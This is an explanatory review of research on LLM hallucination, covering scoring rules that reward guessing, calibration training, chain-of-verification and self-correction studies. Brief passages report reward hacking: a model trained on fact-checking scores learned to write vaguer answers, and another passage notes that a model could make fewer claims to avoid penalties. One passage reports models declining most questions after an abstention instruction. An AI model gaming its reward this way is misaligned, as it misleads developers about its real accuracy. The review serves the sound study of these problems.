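For a birthday that the training text never mentioned, I is zero and m is 365, so the error rate is at least about 88%. A random guess is wrong 99.7% of the time, so this bound is loose, but it holds however long the model reasons. Abstentions also count as failures, so the bound limits accuracy but doesn't show whether the model will hallucinate.

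The theorem does not apply when the information is already in the weights or the prompt. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Most of the failures on Wikipedia facts in the previous section also involved facts that leading models had stored.

Longer reasoning can help when the model has access to outside evidence. Zhao, Hooi and Ng tested GPT-5 mini on 200 difficult questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark for research with a search tool. With search, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut the hallucination rate from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, using almost 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the hallucination rate by more than 10 percentage points.

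### Wrong answers that look confident

A wrong answer does less harm if it is marked as doubtful. Software can look for signs of doubt in, for example, the probabilities a model assigns to its words or how much its answers vary. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) examined whether these signs remain when the model reasons before answering.

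They began with multiple-choice questions, where one can read off the probability of each option. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

If a model assigns a probability of 25% to each of four answers, the entropy is 2 bits. It falls to about 0.24 bits if the model assigns 97% to one answer and 1% to each of the other three. Low entropy means that the model strongly favours one answer, whether that answer is right or wrong.

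AUROC measures how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Perfect separation gives 100%, and scores unrelated to correctness give 50%.

On MMLU, a large set of academic and professional questions, chain-of-thought prompting had these effects:

| Model | Accuracy | Entropy (paper's scale) | AUROC |
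|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.79% → 91.57% | 46.94 → 21.39 | 79.97% → 76.07% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54.62% → 77.36% | 80.74 → 10.56 | 71.78% → 64.23% |

Both models made fewer mistakes, but their confidence became less useful for detecting the mistakes that remained. After reasoning, the distilled DeepSeek model was more confident than the other model but wrong more often. The accuracy figures need some caution because Meta reported only 73% for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU with chain-of-thought.

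A lower AUROC doesn't necessarily mean that more errors go undetected. Llama made about 192 errors per 1,000 questions without reasoning and 84 with it. Reasoning may have fixed the errors made with the least confidence, which are the easiest to detect, and left the more confident ones. A user could then face fewer undetected errors in total even though the detector had become worse at distinguishing errors from correct answers.

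Cheng and colleagues then tested eight detectors on free-text answers and news summaries. AUROC fell in 440 (57%) of the 768 combinations of detector, model, prompt and dataset. If reasoning only shifted the scores at random, we would expect a fall in about half, so this is evidence of modest harm overall, though the count doesn't measure the size of the declines.

Chain-of-thought impaired some hallucination detectors more than others. One method asks the model how certain it is. When a model wrongly answered a question about Walter Matthau's first film, chain-of-thought led it to add that it was relying on IMDb and Wikipedia, and its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Cheng and colleagues conclude that methods comparing repeated answers held up best, because the correct film, *The Kentuckian*, still appeared in a few samples.

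Their counts support this only in part. Each detector had 96 comparisons. A score based on the model's attention, which tracks how much weight it gives to different parts of the text, declined in only 41. EigenScore, which measures how much repeated answers differ inside the model, declined in 48. SelfCheckGPT-NLI, which looks for contradictions between repeated answers, declined in 56, and a version of SelfCheckGPT that prompts a model to judge the answers declined in 68. But the attention score declined in 19 of 24 comparisons on summaries, so the best choice seems to depend on the task.

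### When a guess pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because most tests reward guessing. Right-or-wrong grading gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, so even an unlikely guess has a higher expected score than abstaining.

Now suppose a wrong answer costs k points. The expected score for answering is

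p × 1 − (1 − p) × k

which is above zero only if p > k/(1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence t, set this threshold equal to t and solve for the penalty:

k = t/(1 − t)

The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 (misprinted as 2 in the paper) and 9 points for t = 0.9. Kalai and colleagues propose stating t in the instructions to every question, so that the required confidence is explicit. They also propose adding such penalties to the main tests that developers compete on, instead of creating more hallucination tests. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined graded answers as simply right or wrong.

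The SimpleQA results in the first section show how sensitive rankings are to the scoring rule. o4-mini answered more questions correctly than GPT-5 mini, but with a penalty of 1 point per error, it scores −56.2 per 100 questions and GPT-5 mini scores −4.8. Any penalty above about 0.08 points per error puts GPT-5 mini ahead.

Some scores look as if they punish guessing but do so only mildly. SimpleQA's F-score combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over attempted ones. With c right answers, i wrong ones and n abstentions,

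F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

If a model answers one more question, with probability p of being right, it adds 1 to the denominator of its F-score and, on average, 2p to the numerator. The answer therefore tends to raise the F-score, F, whenever p > F/2. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5's F-score stayed at about 52%, so a guess with a 27% chance of being right would have raised it on average.

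Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice for an ideal test-taker under right-or-wrong grading. The proof doesn't establish how trained models behave, or how much of today's hallucination comes from developers trying to raise these scores. Training could reward guessing for other reasons, such as users preferring a confident answer. The proposal is sensible either way, since a leaderboard that doesn't count false answers can't show which models avoid them.

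A penalty also helps only if the model's confidence is a usable guide to its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues reproduce an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning. If chain-of-thought makes wrong answers look certain, as Cheng and colleagues found, a model could apply the threshold correctly and still give false answers.

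Models can also overreact to such instructions. When Zhao, Hooi and Ng told GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 to answer only if they were sure, both declined over 80% of the questions, and the team had to drop the instruction for them. Without it, wrong answers on SimpleQA exceeded 70% for o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash and 90% for Qwen3-8B. Telling a model to abstain when unsure may be the easiest way to reduce false answers, but the effect varies so much that anyone using it should also count the right answers lost.

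No single penalty for wrong answers is correct for every use, either. A wrong drug dose is much worse than a wrong film title, and someone looking for leads may prefer a guess to no answer. Kalai and colleagues accept that their thresholds would be somewhat arbitrary, and that grading answers only as correct, wrong or "I don't know" leaves out hedged answers, such as "sometime in autumn" for a birthday.

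### Training models to reason about facts

Right-or-wrong grading affects a model more directly when it is the reward in training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) points out that almost all successful reinforcement learning for reasoning uses this kind of reward, which often makes models less calibrated and more likely to give wrong answers on tasks they weren't trained on. A model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right.

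The paper's method, RLCR, has the model state a confidence q with its answer and adds the Brier score, a penalty for the squared gap between q and the outcome. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

y − (q − y)²

For an answer with probability p of being right, the average reward works out as

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero when q = p, so the reward favors stating confidence accurately. The first term grows with p, so the reward also favors the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.04 on average if the model states 20% confidence, and −0.60 if it states 100%. The trained models improved in both accuracy and calibration. RLCR does not itself teach abstention, but a developer could withhold answers whose stated confidence falls below a threshold.

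Long answers need a different reward because each one mixes true and false claims. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta first used automatic fact-checking scores alone as the reward. The model learned to raise its score by writing less detailed or less relevant answers, the weakness of precision scores described in the first section. The researchers then rewarded precision, detail and relevance together. On six tests, hallucination fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points while the level of detail rose by 23%.

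Both results show that the effect of reasoning on hallucination depends on what training rewarded, which a user can't change by adding "think step by step" to a prompt.

### Hallucination in the newest models

Many of the figures above are already out of date. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated tests behind 50 widely cited claims about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. One claim came from a 2023 study in which 55% of the references in ChatGPT's short literature reviews were fake. With the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a reference, though some other models still invented them. In a blog post about the study, *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) describes the rate of fake references for the leading models as "at or approaching zero".

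Queen and Zou classify a claim as expired if the fitted trend has fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less. The claim that models invent references has expired by this standard, but the claim that they hallucinate in niche domains has only weakened. The comparison covers whole models, so it cannot separate the improvement due to reasoning from that due to better recall or more abstention.

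Older mistakes remain in the literature. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 alone were hallucinated. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. This is compatible with Queen and Zou, because researchers wrote those papers with earlier models and with varying care.

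Language models still have limited recall of obscure facts. Even the top model on AA-Omniscience fails to correctly answer about a third of the questions. Its accuracy score does not distinguish the questions where it made up an answer from those where it abstained.

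## Chain-of-verification step by step

Models often get a fact wrong in an answer but right when asked about it separately, as in the snowballing experiments by Zhang and colleagues. Chain-of-verification (CoVe) uses this by having the model draft an answer, write questions that test the draft, answer those questions and then revise the draft. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) tested the procedure without a search engine or other outside evidence. The same model carries out every step, so CoVe can only bring out facts already in its weights.

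### The four steps

The main example is the request "Name some politicians who were born in NY, New York", which ChatGPT answered badly.

| Step | What the prompt contains | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The request | A list with Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump, Michael Bloomberg and others |
| Plan | The request and the draft | "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" and similar questions about the other names |
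| Answer | The checking questions | Chicago for Clinton, Queens in New York City for Trump, Boston for Bloomberg |
| Revise | The draft and the checking questions with their answers | A list with Trump, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and others, without Clinton and Bloomberg |

The example shows only the top of each list, so Ocasio-Cortez may have been further down in the draft.

Most of the experiments used Llama 65B, which was not trained to follow instructions, so each prompt included a few worked examples of the step it covered. For biographies, the examples in the planning prompt paired a fact from the text with a question that tests it. The model worked through its draft one sentence at a time because the whole text would have made the prompt too long. The model could word the questions freely, so to test a statement that the Mexican–American War lasted from 1846 to 1848, it might ask when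 the war started and ended.

The revision prompt introduces the answers to the verification questions with the words "From another source", although the same model wrote them. This wording presumably makes the model more likely to contradict its draft.

### What the model can see when it checks

There are four versions of CoVe, which differ mainly in the third step:

- In the joint version, the model plans and answers the checking questions in one go. Every answer follows the original request, the draft and the earlier checking answers.
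- In the two-step version, a new prompt contains the checking questions but not the draft. The model can still see its answers to earlier checking questions.
- In the factored version, each checking question gets its own prompt, so the model sees neither the draft nor the other questions.
- Factor+revise works like the factored version but adds a prompt for each fact, which compares the checking answer with the draft.

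Hiding the draft should help because a language model continues the text in its prompt. If the prompt contains a list of politicians born in New York with Clinton at the top, "New York" becomes a more likely answer to the question of where she was born. Without the list, the answer depends only on the question and the model's weights. The factored version also stops a mistake in one checking answer from affecting the next.

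This removes copying, but it doesn't make the check independent. A model that strongly associates Clinton with New York could give the same wrong answer twice. The question can also contain the error. "When did Haruki Murakami win the Nobel Prize?" presupposes that he won it, and a model that sees only this question may well give a year.

The comparison prompt in factor+revise has to show the draft again, but only one fact at a time. The model labels each fact as consistent, partially consistent or inconsistent with the checking answer, and repeats any consistent part. In one example, the draft mentions the de facto secession of Texas "in the 1835 Texas Revolution". The model answers 1836 when a separate question asks for the year Texas seceded from Mexico, and the revised text omits the secession. The draft was defensible, though, because the revolution began in 1835 and Texas declared independence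 in 1836. The revision dropped useful information because correct dates for two slightly different events looked like a contradiction.

### Results with Llama 65B

Dhuliawala and colleagues used four tests. The first had 56 questions built from the database Wikidata, such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?". Each has about 600 correct answers, but Llama 65B listed only three or four names on average. The second used 55 Wikipedia categories, such as endemic orchids of Vietnam, with about eight correct answers each. In the third, the model had to answer 418 MultiSpanQA questions from memory. Each question asked for several short answers, such as who invented the first printing press and in what year. In the fourth, the model wrote biographies, which the researchers scored with an automatic version of FActScore.

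The baseline was Llama 65B with the same worked examples but no checking. These are the results for the Wikidata lists and the biographies, with the number of right and wrong items in an average answer:

| Test and method | Precision | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata, baseline | 17% | 0.59 | 2.95 |
| Wikidata, joint | 29% | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| Wikidata, two-step | 36% | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Wikidata, factored | 32% | 0.38 | 0.79 |
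| Biographies, baseline | 55.9% | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Biographies, joint | 60.8% | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Biographies, factored | 63.7% | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Biographies, factor+revise | 71.4% | 8.8 | 3.5 |

The paper reports the Wikidata counts directly. The biography counts above are approximate, calculated by multiplying the paper's FActScore by its average number of facts.

On the Wikipedia categories, precision rose from 12% to 15% with joint CoVe, 21% with two-step and 22% with factored. On MultiSpanQA, the researchers measured the F1 score, which combines precision with recall (the share of all the correct answers that the model gives). F1 rose from 0.39 to 0.46 with joint CoVe and 0.48 with factored.

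The factored version beat the joint version on all four tests, which is consistent with the idea that a visible draft leads the model to repeat its errors. The difference was modest, about 3 percentage points for biographies. Adding the explicit comparison gained another 7.7 points and kept more of the true facts. For long answers, how the model compares its two answers seems to matter more than whether it could see the draft while checking.

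Chain-of-thought prompting did not help on any of these tests. The researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the prompts for Llama 2 70B Chat, an instruction-tuned model. Its precision fell from 12% to 8% on Wikidata and from 5% to 3% on the categories, its F1 on MultiSpanQA fell from 0.20 to 0.17, and its FActScore stayed at about 41%. The phrase made the Wikidata lists longer, raising the average number of right entries from 0.55 to 0.75 and of wrong entries from 3.93 to 8.92.

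This agrees with Kojima and colleagues' early results on general knowledge, but it does not fairly compare chain-of-thought with CoVe. The two methods ran on different models, and Llama 2 had no worked examples. The researchers also used software to extract names from Llama 2's responses, and it may have counted some names that appeared only in the reasoning.

### How much of the gain is deletion

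Precision can rise because the model corrected its mistakes or because it deleted them. On lists and biographies, deletion alone can explain the whole gain.

The biographies initially averaged about 9.3 true and 7.3 false facts. After factor+revise, they averaged 8.8 true and 3.5 false ones. If the model had corrected many false facts, the number of true facts should have risen, but it fell by about 0.5. The model may still have corrected some facts and deleted as many true ones, since averages show only the net change. The revised biographies contained slightly less correct information but about half as much false information, which is an improvement for readers who can't tell the two apart.

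The prompts encourage deletion. When a fact conflicts with the checking answer, the worked examples label it inconsistent without giving a replacement. The model then writes the revised text from the remaining facts. For lists, a checking question rarely produces a replacement anyway. For example, learning that Hillary Clinton was born in Chicago doesn't provide the name of another politician from New York.

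Over all 56 Wikidata questions, the drafts contained about 198 entries in total, of which 33 were right. After two-step CoVe, 59 entries remained, of which 21 were right. The procedure removed 77% of the wrong entries and 36% of the right ones. Dhuliawala and colleagues call the loss of right answers "relatively small", which is fair compared with the number of errors removed, but someone who needs names would miss more than a third of the correct ones.

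The checking answers contained useful information, since random deletion down to 59 entries would have left about 10 correct ones, a precision of 17%.

MultiSpanQA is the exception, because recall rose from 0.38 to 0.46. Deleting items cannot raise recall, so the revised answers must have included correct items that the drafts lacked. This probably happened because an open question, such as who invented the printing press, leads the model to produce the missing name, which it can then add to its answer.

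The 2024 version of the paper by Dhuliawala and colleagues adds an experiment with GPT-3, where factor+revise raised the FActScore from 45.3% to 68.6% and cut the number of facts from 15.6 to 9.0. True facts therefore fell from 7.1 to 6.2, and false ones from 8.5 to 2.8. In the same experiment, the best-scoring version of SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated samples, left only about 3.9 true facts.

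The survey *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that researchers testing revision also report how much of the draft's supported content survived. Its example is EFEC, an editing system that raised the share of supported content by 12.9 points but preserved the original text's intent in only 16% of cases.

### Why short questions work better

Dhuliawala and colleagues explain CoVe's success with a comparison from the Wikidata test. Only about 17% of the names Llama 65B listed were right, but it answered about 70% of the separate questions about those names correctly.

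The two figures measure different tasks. To make the list, the model has to name politicians born in a given city, whereas a checking question asks where a given politician was born. The second task is easier because texts about a politician usually mention a birthplace. The 70% figure therefore doesn't show that the model "knew" 70% of the answers to the original question.

The 70% figure helps explain the loss of right entries. If the model also answers 70% of the questions about them correctly, about 23 of the 33 should pass the check, which is close to the 21 that did. A wrong checking answer almost always counts against a right entry, because it makes a true claim look false. It lets a wrong entry pass only if it happens to name the same city as the request. Even so, precision reached only 36%, because the drafts contained five wrong entries for every right one and nearly a quarter of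 the wrong ones passed.

The wording of the questions also made a difference. The researchers compared three kinds on the Wikipedia categories:

| Checking questions | Joint | Factored |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed template, "Does X answer the question" | 13% | 16% |
| Yes-or-no questions written by the model | 15% | 19% |
| Open questions written by the model | 15% | 22% |

A yes-or-no question repeats the claim it is meant to test, so the model sees part of the draft again. When asked for Fumio Kishida's date of birth, ChatGPT correctly answered 29 July 1957, but it also said yes when asked whether he was born on 27 July. When asked whether John F. Kennedy Jr. was born in Boston, it said yes and then named the hospital in Washington, D.C., where he was born.

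These examples are convincing, but the table alone is weak evidence. Factored CoVe left about two entries per answer, or 112 in total, so the gap between yes-or-no and open questions is three or four entries. Joint CoVe showed no gap, which makes sense because the prompt contains the whole draft with either type of question.

### What it costs

For factor+revise, the 2024 version puts the maximum number of prompts at

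1 + s + 2f

for a draft with s sentences and f facts. The draft takes one prompt, planning takes one per sentence, and each fact needs one prompt to answer its checking question and another to compare the answer with the draft.

A biography with 8 sentences and 17 facts would need 1 + 8 + 34 = 43 prompts, compared with one for an unchecked answer. The checking questions don't depend on each other, so a computer can run them at the same time, and the waiting time grows much less than the computation. By the same count, ChatProtect, a method that searches for contradictions in a model's output, could need up to 73 prompts for this biography. It raised GPT-3's FActScore only from 45.3% to 48.5%.

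The joint version needs fewer prompts because the model plans and answers the questions together, but it scored lower on biographies.

### How far the evidence reaches

The original experiments used models from 2023 or earlier, which made far more mistakes than current ones. Two of the four test sets had fewer than 60 questions. The Wikipedia categories were harder than the Wikidata lists, but *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025) points out that they are an easier subset of the QUEST dataset, without the questions that combine several conditions.

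Some of the reported precisions for these categories also don't match the counts of right and wrong entries. The two-step version reportedly produced 0.50 right and 0.52 wrong entries per answer, which would be a precision of 49%, not 21%. For the factored version, the counts imply 25% rather than 22%. The baseline and joint results are consistent, as are all the Wikidata results.

Automatic scoring matters most for the claim that Llama 65B with CoVe beat PerplexityAI, which had a search engine. The automatic FActScore was 71.4% for Llama and 61.6% for PerplexityAI, but human annotators in the original FActScore study gave PerplexityAI 71.5%. The scoring software evidently underrated PerplexityAI, so Llama's advantage may not exist. PerplexityAI also wrote much longer biographies, averaging 40.8 facts to Llama's 12.3, and still did better on the rarest facts.

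Length alone doesn't explain the scores, since cutting Llama 2's biographies to ten sentences raised its FActScore only from 41.3% to 42.7%. The researchers tested only false statements of fact, not faulty reasoning or opinions. *Beyond Component Strength* (2025) adds that they did not measure how CoVe handles unanswerable questions or whether it makes a model overconfident.

Later tests give a less favourable picture. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, applied CoVe to newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with about 100 questions per dataset. These are the average accuracies on three of the datasets:

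| Dataset | Baseline | Chain-of-thought | CoVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 80.8% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 80.0% | 78.0% | 78.5% |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 86.5% | 92.0% | 92.2% |

CoVe did no better here than a single request for reasoning, which takes much less computation. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it did much better, with accuracy rising from 18.6% to 37.4%. But GPQA questions have four options, so the 18.6% baseline is worse than guessing, and part of the gain may come from responses that were easier to score.

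On chemistry questions, CoVe without tools brought no improvement in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026).

### Later methods built on CoVe

Many researchers have kept the basic structure but changed where the answers to the checking questions come from or what happens after a mismatch. *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries* (2025) followed the same four steps but took the answers from the model's memory, the original article or a search engine. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) added document search because CoVe without outside data may confirm a wrong answer. Researchers have also applied CoVe to tasks other than factual recall. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) used it to refine code while generating software tests, and *Structure Enables Effective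 Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) adapted the factored version to mathematics, with two to four questions about the steps of a solution.

*Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that keeps the checker's context separate from the main agent's, for the same reason that factored CoVe hides the draft. The checker tests a single claim by looking for counterexamples or checking a name, date or number, because solving the whole problem again could introduce new errors. It then reports which claim failed and what needs repair.

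### Teaching the procedure to a model

Two methods from 2026 put the procedure into training, so that users don't need dozens of prompts. VeriFY, introduced in *Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026), trains small and medium-sized models on written examples of checking. In each example, the model answers a trivia question, answers a related checking question without seeing its first answer, and then answers the original question again. If its two answers to the original question agree, it gives that answer, and otherwise it abstains.

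A larger model wrote the checking questions for the training examples and judged whether the answers agreed. The examples contain false answers, which the model being trained might learn as facts. The researchers therefore left the false answers in the text but did not train the model to reproduce them.

On TriviaQA, the version that excluded everything up to the last false answer changed the results of Gemma-2-9B as follows:

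| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.0% | 22.0% | 0.9% |
| After training | 74.7% | 10.0% | 15.3% |

The paper also reports how many abstentions replaced right answers, so deletion can be separated from correction. After training, 15.3% of answers were abstentions, of which 4.5 percentage points replaced right answers and 10.8 replaced wrong answers or earlier abstentions. At most 72.5% of all answers can therefore have been right both before and after, so at least 2.2% became right through training. There were about five appropriate abstentions for every answer that went from wrong to right. Some of the newly right answers may come from further training on trivia rather than from the checks.

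An older method, which trains models to abstain on questions they previously got wrong, reduced Gemma-2-9B's wrong answers further, to 6.9%, but also reduced its right answers to 64.3%. VeriFY's trade-off between avoiding wrong answers and keeping right ones was worse on unfamiliar questions. On HotpotQA, the same version raised Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on the questions it attempted from 44.2% to 54.3%, but the model abstained on about 18% of the questions it could have answered correctly.

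*MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses one model for every step, but for questions that come with documents. The model first writes an answer from the documents. It then splits the answer into claims and turns them into questions, with a focus on numbers. Finally, it answers these questions from the documents without seeing the first answer. The researchers used any mismatch as a penalty in reinforcement learning instead of revising the text. The reward is 0 if every claim matches and −1 if even one doesn't. The training uses the model's own checks, so no one has to supply the correct answers.

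This training raised the average share of Llama 3.1 8B's responses that agreed with the documents from 55.2% to about 75% on two hallucination tests, RAGTruth and FaithBench. On FACTS Grounding, which tests whether a response is fully supported by a long document, the best version's score rose from 57.1% to 85.2%. Penalising any mismatch worked better than penalising in proportion to the share of wrong claims, averaging 61.3% against 55.5% over seven tests.

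Those gains are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers saved the model every 20 training steps and reported the version with the best average on the evaluation tests. A model could also avoid penalties by making fewer claims, the same weakness that precision scores have.

### When a revision does more harm than good

In *When Self-Verification Hurts* (November 2026), Guo, Liang and colleagues measured separately how much CoVe repairs answers and how much it damages them. They gave three open-weight models financial reports and questions about them. They split each complete answer into requirements, such as the correct sales figure for the correct year, and compared the models' answers before and after revision.

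| Method | Missed requirements recovered | Correct requirements damaged | Prompts per question after the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general request to check and revise | 8.1% | 6.7% | 1 |
| Factored CoVe | 11.7% | 4.8% | 4.00 |
| Calibrated Answer Repair | 14.6% | 2.1% | 1.54 |

In this test, the CoVe prompts included the relevant passages, so the model did not depend on memory. CoVe still recovered only about one in nine missed requirements. A common error in the drafts was assigning the right numbers to the wrong year or category. If the model checks only whether a number appears in the report, it will confirm the mistake.

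Whether revision helps depends on how good the draft is. If m is the share of requirements that the draft misses, f the share of those that revision recovers and d the share of correct ones that it damages, the expected change is

m × f − (1 − m) × d

This is positive only if m > d/(f + d). With the average rates in the table, factored CoVe breaks even when a draft misses about 29% of the requirements, and the general request to check breaks even at about 45%. If a draft missed only 10% and the rates stayed the same, CoVe would make it about 3 percentage points worse. Llama 65B's lists were 83% wrong, so a check had many errors to remove and few correct items to damage. Better models make fewer errors to fix, so the same procedure can make their answers worse.

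Guo and colleagues' own method, Calibrated Answer Repair, uses this rule to decide whether to revise. One prompt is used to estimate how much the draft is missing. If revision seems worthwhile, a second prompt specifies which kind of error to look for, where to look and how much the model may change. The method beat CoVe in all nine combinations of model and dataset and used 55% fewer tokens after the draft. However, it learned when and how to revise using 910 to 6,251 example questions per dataset, with detailed lists of what a correct answer must contain, which most chatbot users don't have.

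## Whether a model can correct itself without outside help

Language models can correct some of their own mistakes in arithmetic and logic, but they rarely correct a wrong fact unless something outside the model supplies the right one. To correct an answer, the model must detect the error and then produce a better answer. It can fail at either step, and it can also replace right answers with wrong ones.

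### When a revision lowers the error rate

In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) combine these possibilities in one formula. Let e₀ be the share of claims that are wrong before the check. The other letters, some of which had a different meaning in the rule from Guo and colleagues, are:

- d, the detection recall, is the share of wrong claims that the check flags.
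- r, the repair rate, is the share of flagged wrong claims that become right.
- f, the false-alarm rate, is the share of right claims that the check flags.
- b is the chance that a false alarm ruins a right claim.

A wrong claim becomes right only if the check flags it and the revision repairs it, which has a probability of d × r. The rest stay wrong. A right claim becomes wrong only if the check flags it by mistake and the revision ruins it, which has a probability of f × b. Adding the two groups of errors gives the error rate after correction:

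e₁ = e₀ × (1 − d × r) + (1 − e₀) × f × b

The error rate falls only if the repairs outnumber the ruined answers:

e₀ × d × r > (1 − e₀) × f × b

This is the same break-even condition that Guo and colleagues used, with each of their two rates split into a detection rate and a revision rate. Because these rates multiply, a check that finds 90% of errors but repairs only 10% of those removes 9% of all errors, the same as a check that finds 10% and repairs 90% of those.

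For molecular formulas checked against a database, Polat and colleagues measured e₀ = 0.22, d = 0.82 and r = 0.97. If false alarms do no harm, the formula predicts

0.22 × (1 − 0.82 × 0.97) ≈ 0.045

or 4.5%, and the observed rate was about 4%. The match is reassuring but doesn't test a theory, since the formula only counts the ways in which a claim can end up wrong. It also leaves out abstention, because it covers only claims where the model gave a gradable answer both before and after the check.

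*Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) proves that checking each step of a solution improves accuracy even if the checker is weak, as long as its errors stay within certain bounds.

### A test with single facts

Polat and colleagues gave 528 chemistry and materials questions to Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B. In the main questions, the models had to give a compound's molecular formula, its formation energy (the energy change when it forms from its elements) or a crystal's space group (a class of symmetry). Without any check, the share of wrong formulas rose from 0% for well-known compounds to 58% for the most recent ones, which include new drugs.

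This table gives the share of wrong answers among those the models committed to:

| Method | Molecular formula | Formation energy | Space group | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 21.7% | 31.3% | 5.8% | 1 |
| Self-critique | within 1 point of no check | 38% | within 1 point of no check | 3 |
| CoVe | 18.8% | 29.5% | 6.0% | 4 |
| Database check | 4% | 24% | no significant change | 1.75 |

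In self-critique, the model reviewed and revised its own answer without tools. It corrected 35 wrong formation energies but made 55 right ones wrong. Some of those 55 may have been marked wrong only because the grading software misread one kind of minus sign, which appeared in about a quarter of the CoVe answers on formation energy. The CoVe figure in the table is corrected for this, but the published self-critique figure is not.

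According to the paper, CoVe left results on all three "essentially unchanged" at best. This slightly understates its effect on formulas, where it removed about 13% of the errors, but the database check removed about 80%.

The database check instead uses software to extract the claim from the model's answer and compare it with a reference such as PubChem, a public database of compounds. If the two disagree, the software gives the model the reference value and asks again. Repair succeeded in 80–97% of flagged cases, as expected when the prompt contains the answer. The improvement therefore depended mostly on the detection rate, which was 82% for formulas but only 19% for formation energies. Qwen3-235B got 59% of its formation energies wrong, but the software flagged none of its 57 errors, so its results did not improve.

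Most of the improvement on formulas came from two models. Qwen3-235B's error rate fell from 46% to 1% and DeepSeek v4 Pro's from 20% to 2%, while Claude Sonnet 5's went from 10% to 8% and GPT-5.5's from 1% to 0%. Claude Haiku 4.5, which the team tested separately, got half of its formulas wrong and did not improve. It wrote them with subscript characters that the software could not read.

The team then tried to catch more of the wrong formation energies by flagging answers that varied between samples. This raised detection from 19% to 94–95% but did not improve accuracy. For Claude Sonnet 5, the method also flagged 94% of the right answers, so the flags barely distinguished wrong answers from right ones. The flags also came without a reference value, and only 46% of the flagged answers were right after the model tried again.

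Picking one of eight sampled answers worked better for formation energies, with an error rate of 21%, but took eight times as many model calls as an unchecked answer. Polat and colleagues explain that if the model has learned the right value but recalls it unreliably, that value often appears among the samples. Sampling more answers doesn't help with a formula the model never learned, because it only produces more wrong formulas.

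Another method was to put the reference facts into every prompt from the start. Only 0.3% of the formulas the models gave were wrong, but 42% of responses contained no formula that the software could grade, often because the model discussed the compound without restating the formula in the expected form. If those responses count as failures, this method failed on 43% of formula questions and the database check on 25%. For formation energies, telling the model to restate the value reduced failures to 1%.

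Checking answers against a reference can cause false alarms. For band gaps, an electrical property of materials, the database held calculated values, which are systematically lower than measured ones. Of 116 answers that a simple comparison marked as wrong, 107 were correct measured values.

Correcting a fact doesn't always correct the final answer. On 52 tasks such as computing a molar mass from a formula, the database check left accuracy about the same (83% before and 80% after), partly because nothing checked the arithmetic that followed. When the software also computed the final quantity, accuracy rose to 90%. The method also raised accuracy on the half-lives of isotopes from 81% to 91%, but made no real difference on physical constants, where the models already got 95% right.

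### Why lists can improve when single answers don't

Deletion alone can explain why CoVe more than doubled the precision of Llama 65B's lists, a gain that seems to conflict with these results. Deleting a flagged error from a list always removes it, so the repair rate is effectively 100%. Fixing a wrong molecular formula, however, requires the correct one, which the model may never have learned.

Abstaining would have the same effect on single answers. Suppose a check flags 77% of wrong answers and 36% of right ones, the shares that two-step CoVe removed from the Wikidata lists. If 22 of 100 formulas are wrong and the model withholds every flagged one, about 5 wrong and 50 right formulas remain. Precision rises from 78% to 91%, but the user loses 28 right answers and gains no new ones.

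Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also treat CoVe as a special case in their survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, because many practical tasks, unlike listing politicians, can't be split into easy separate questions.

### The early case against self-correction

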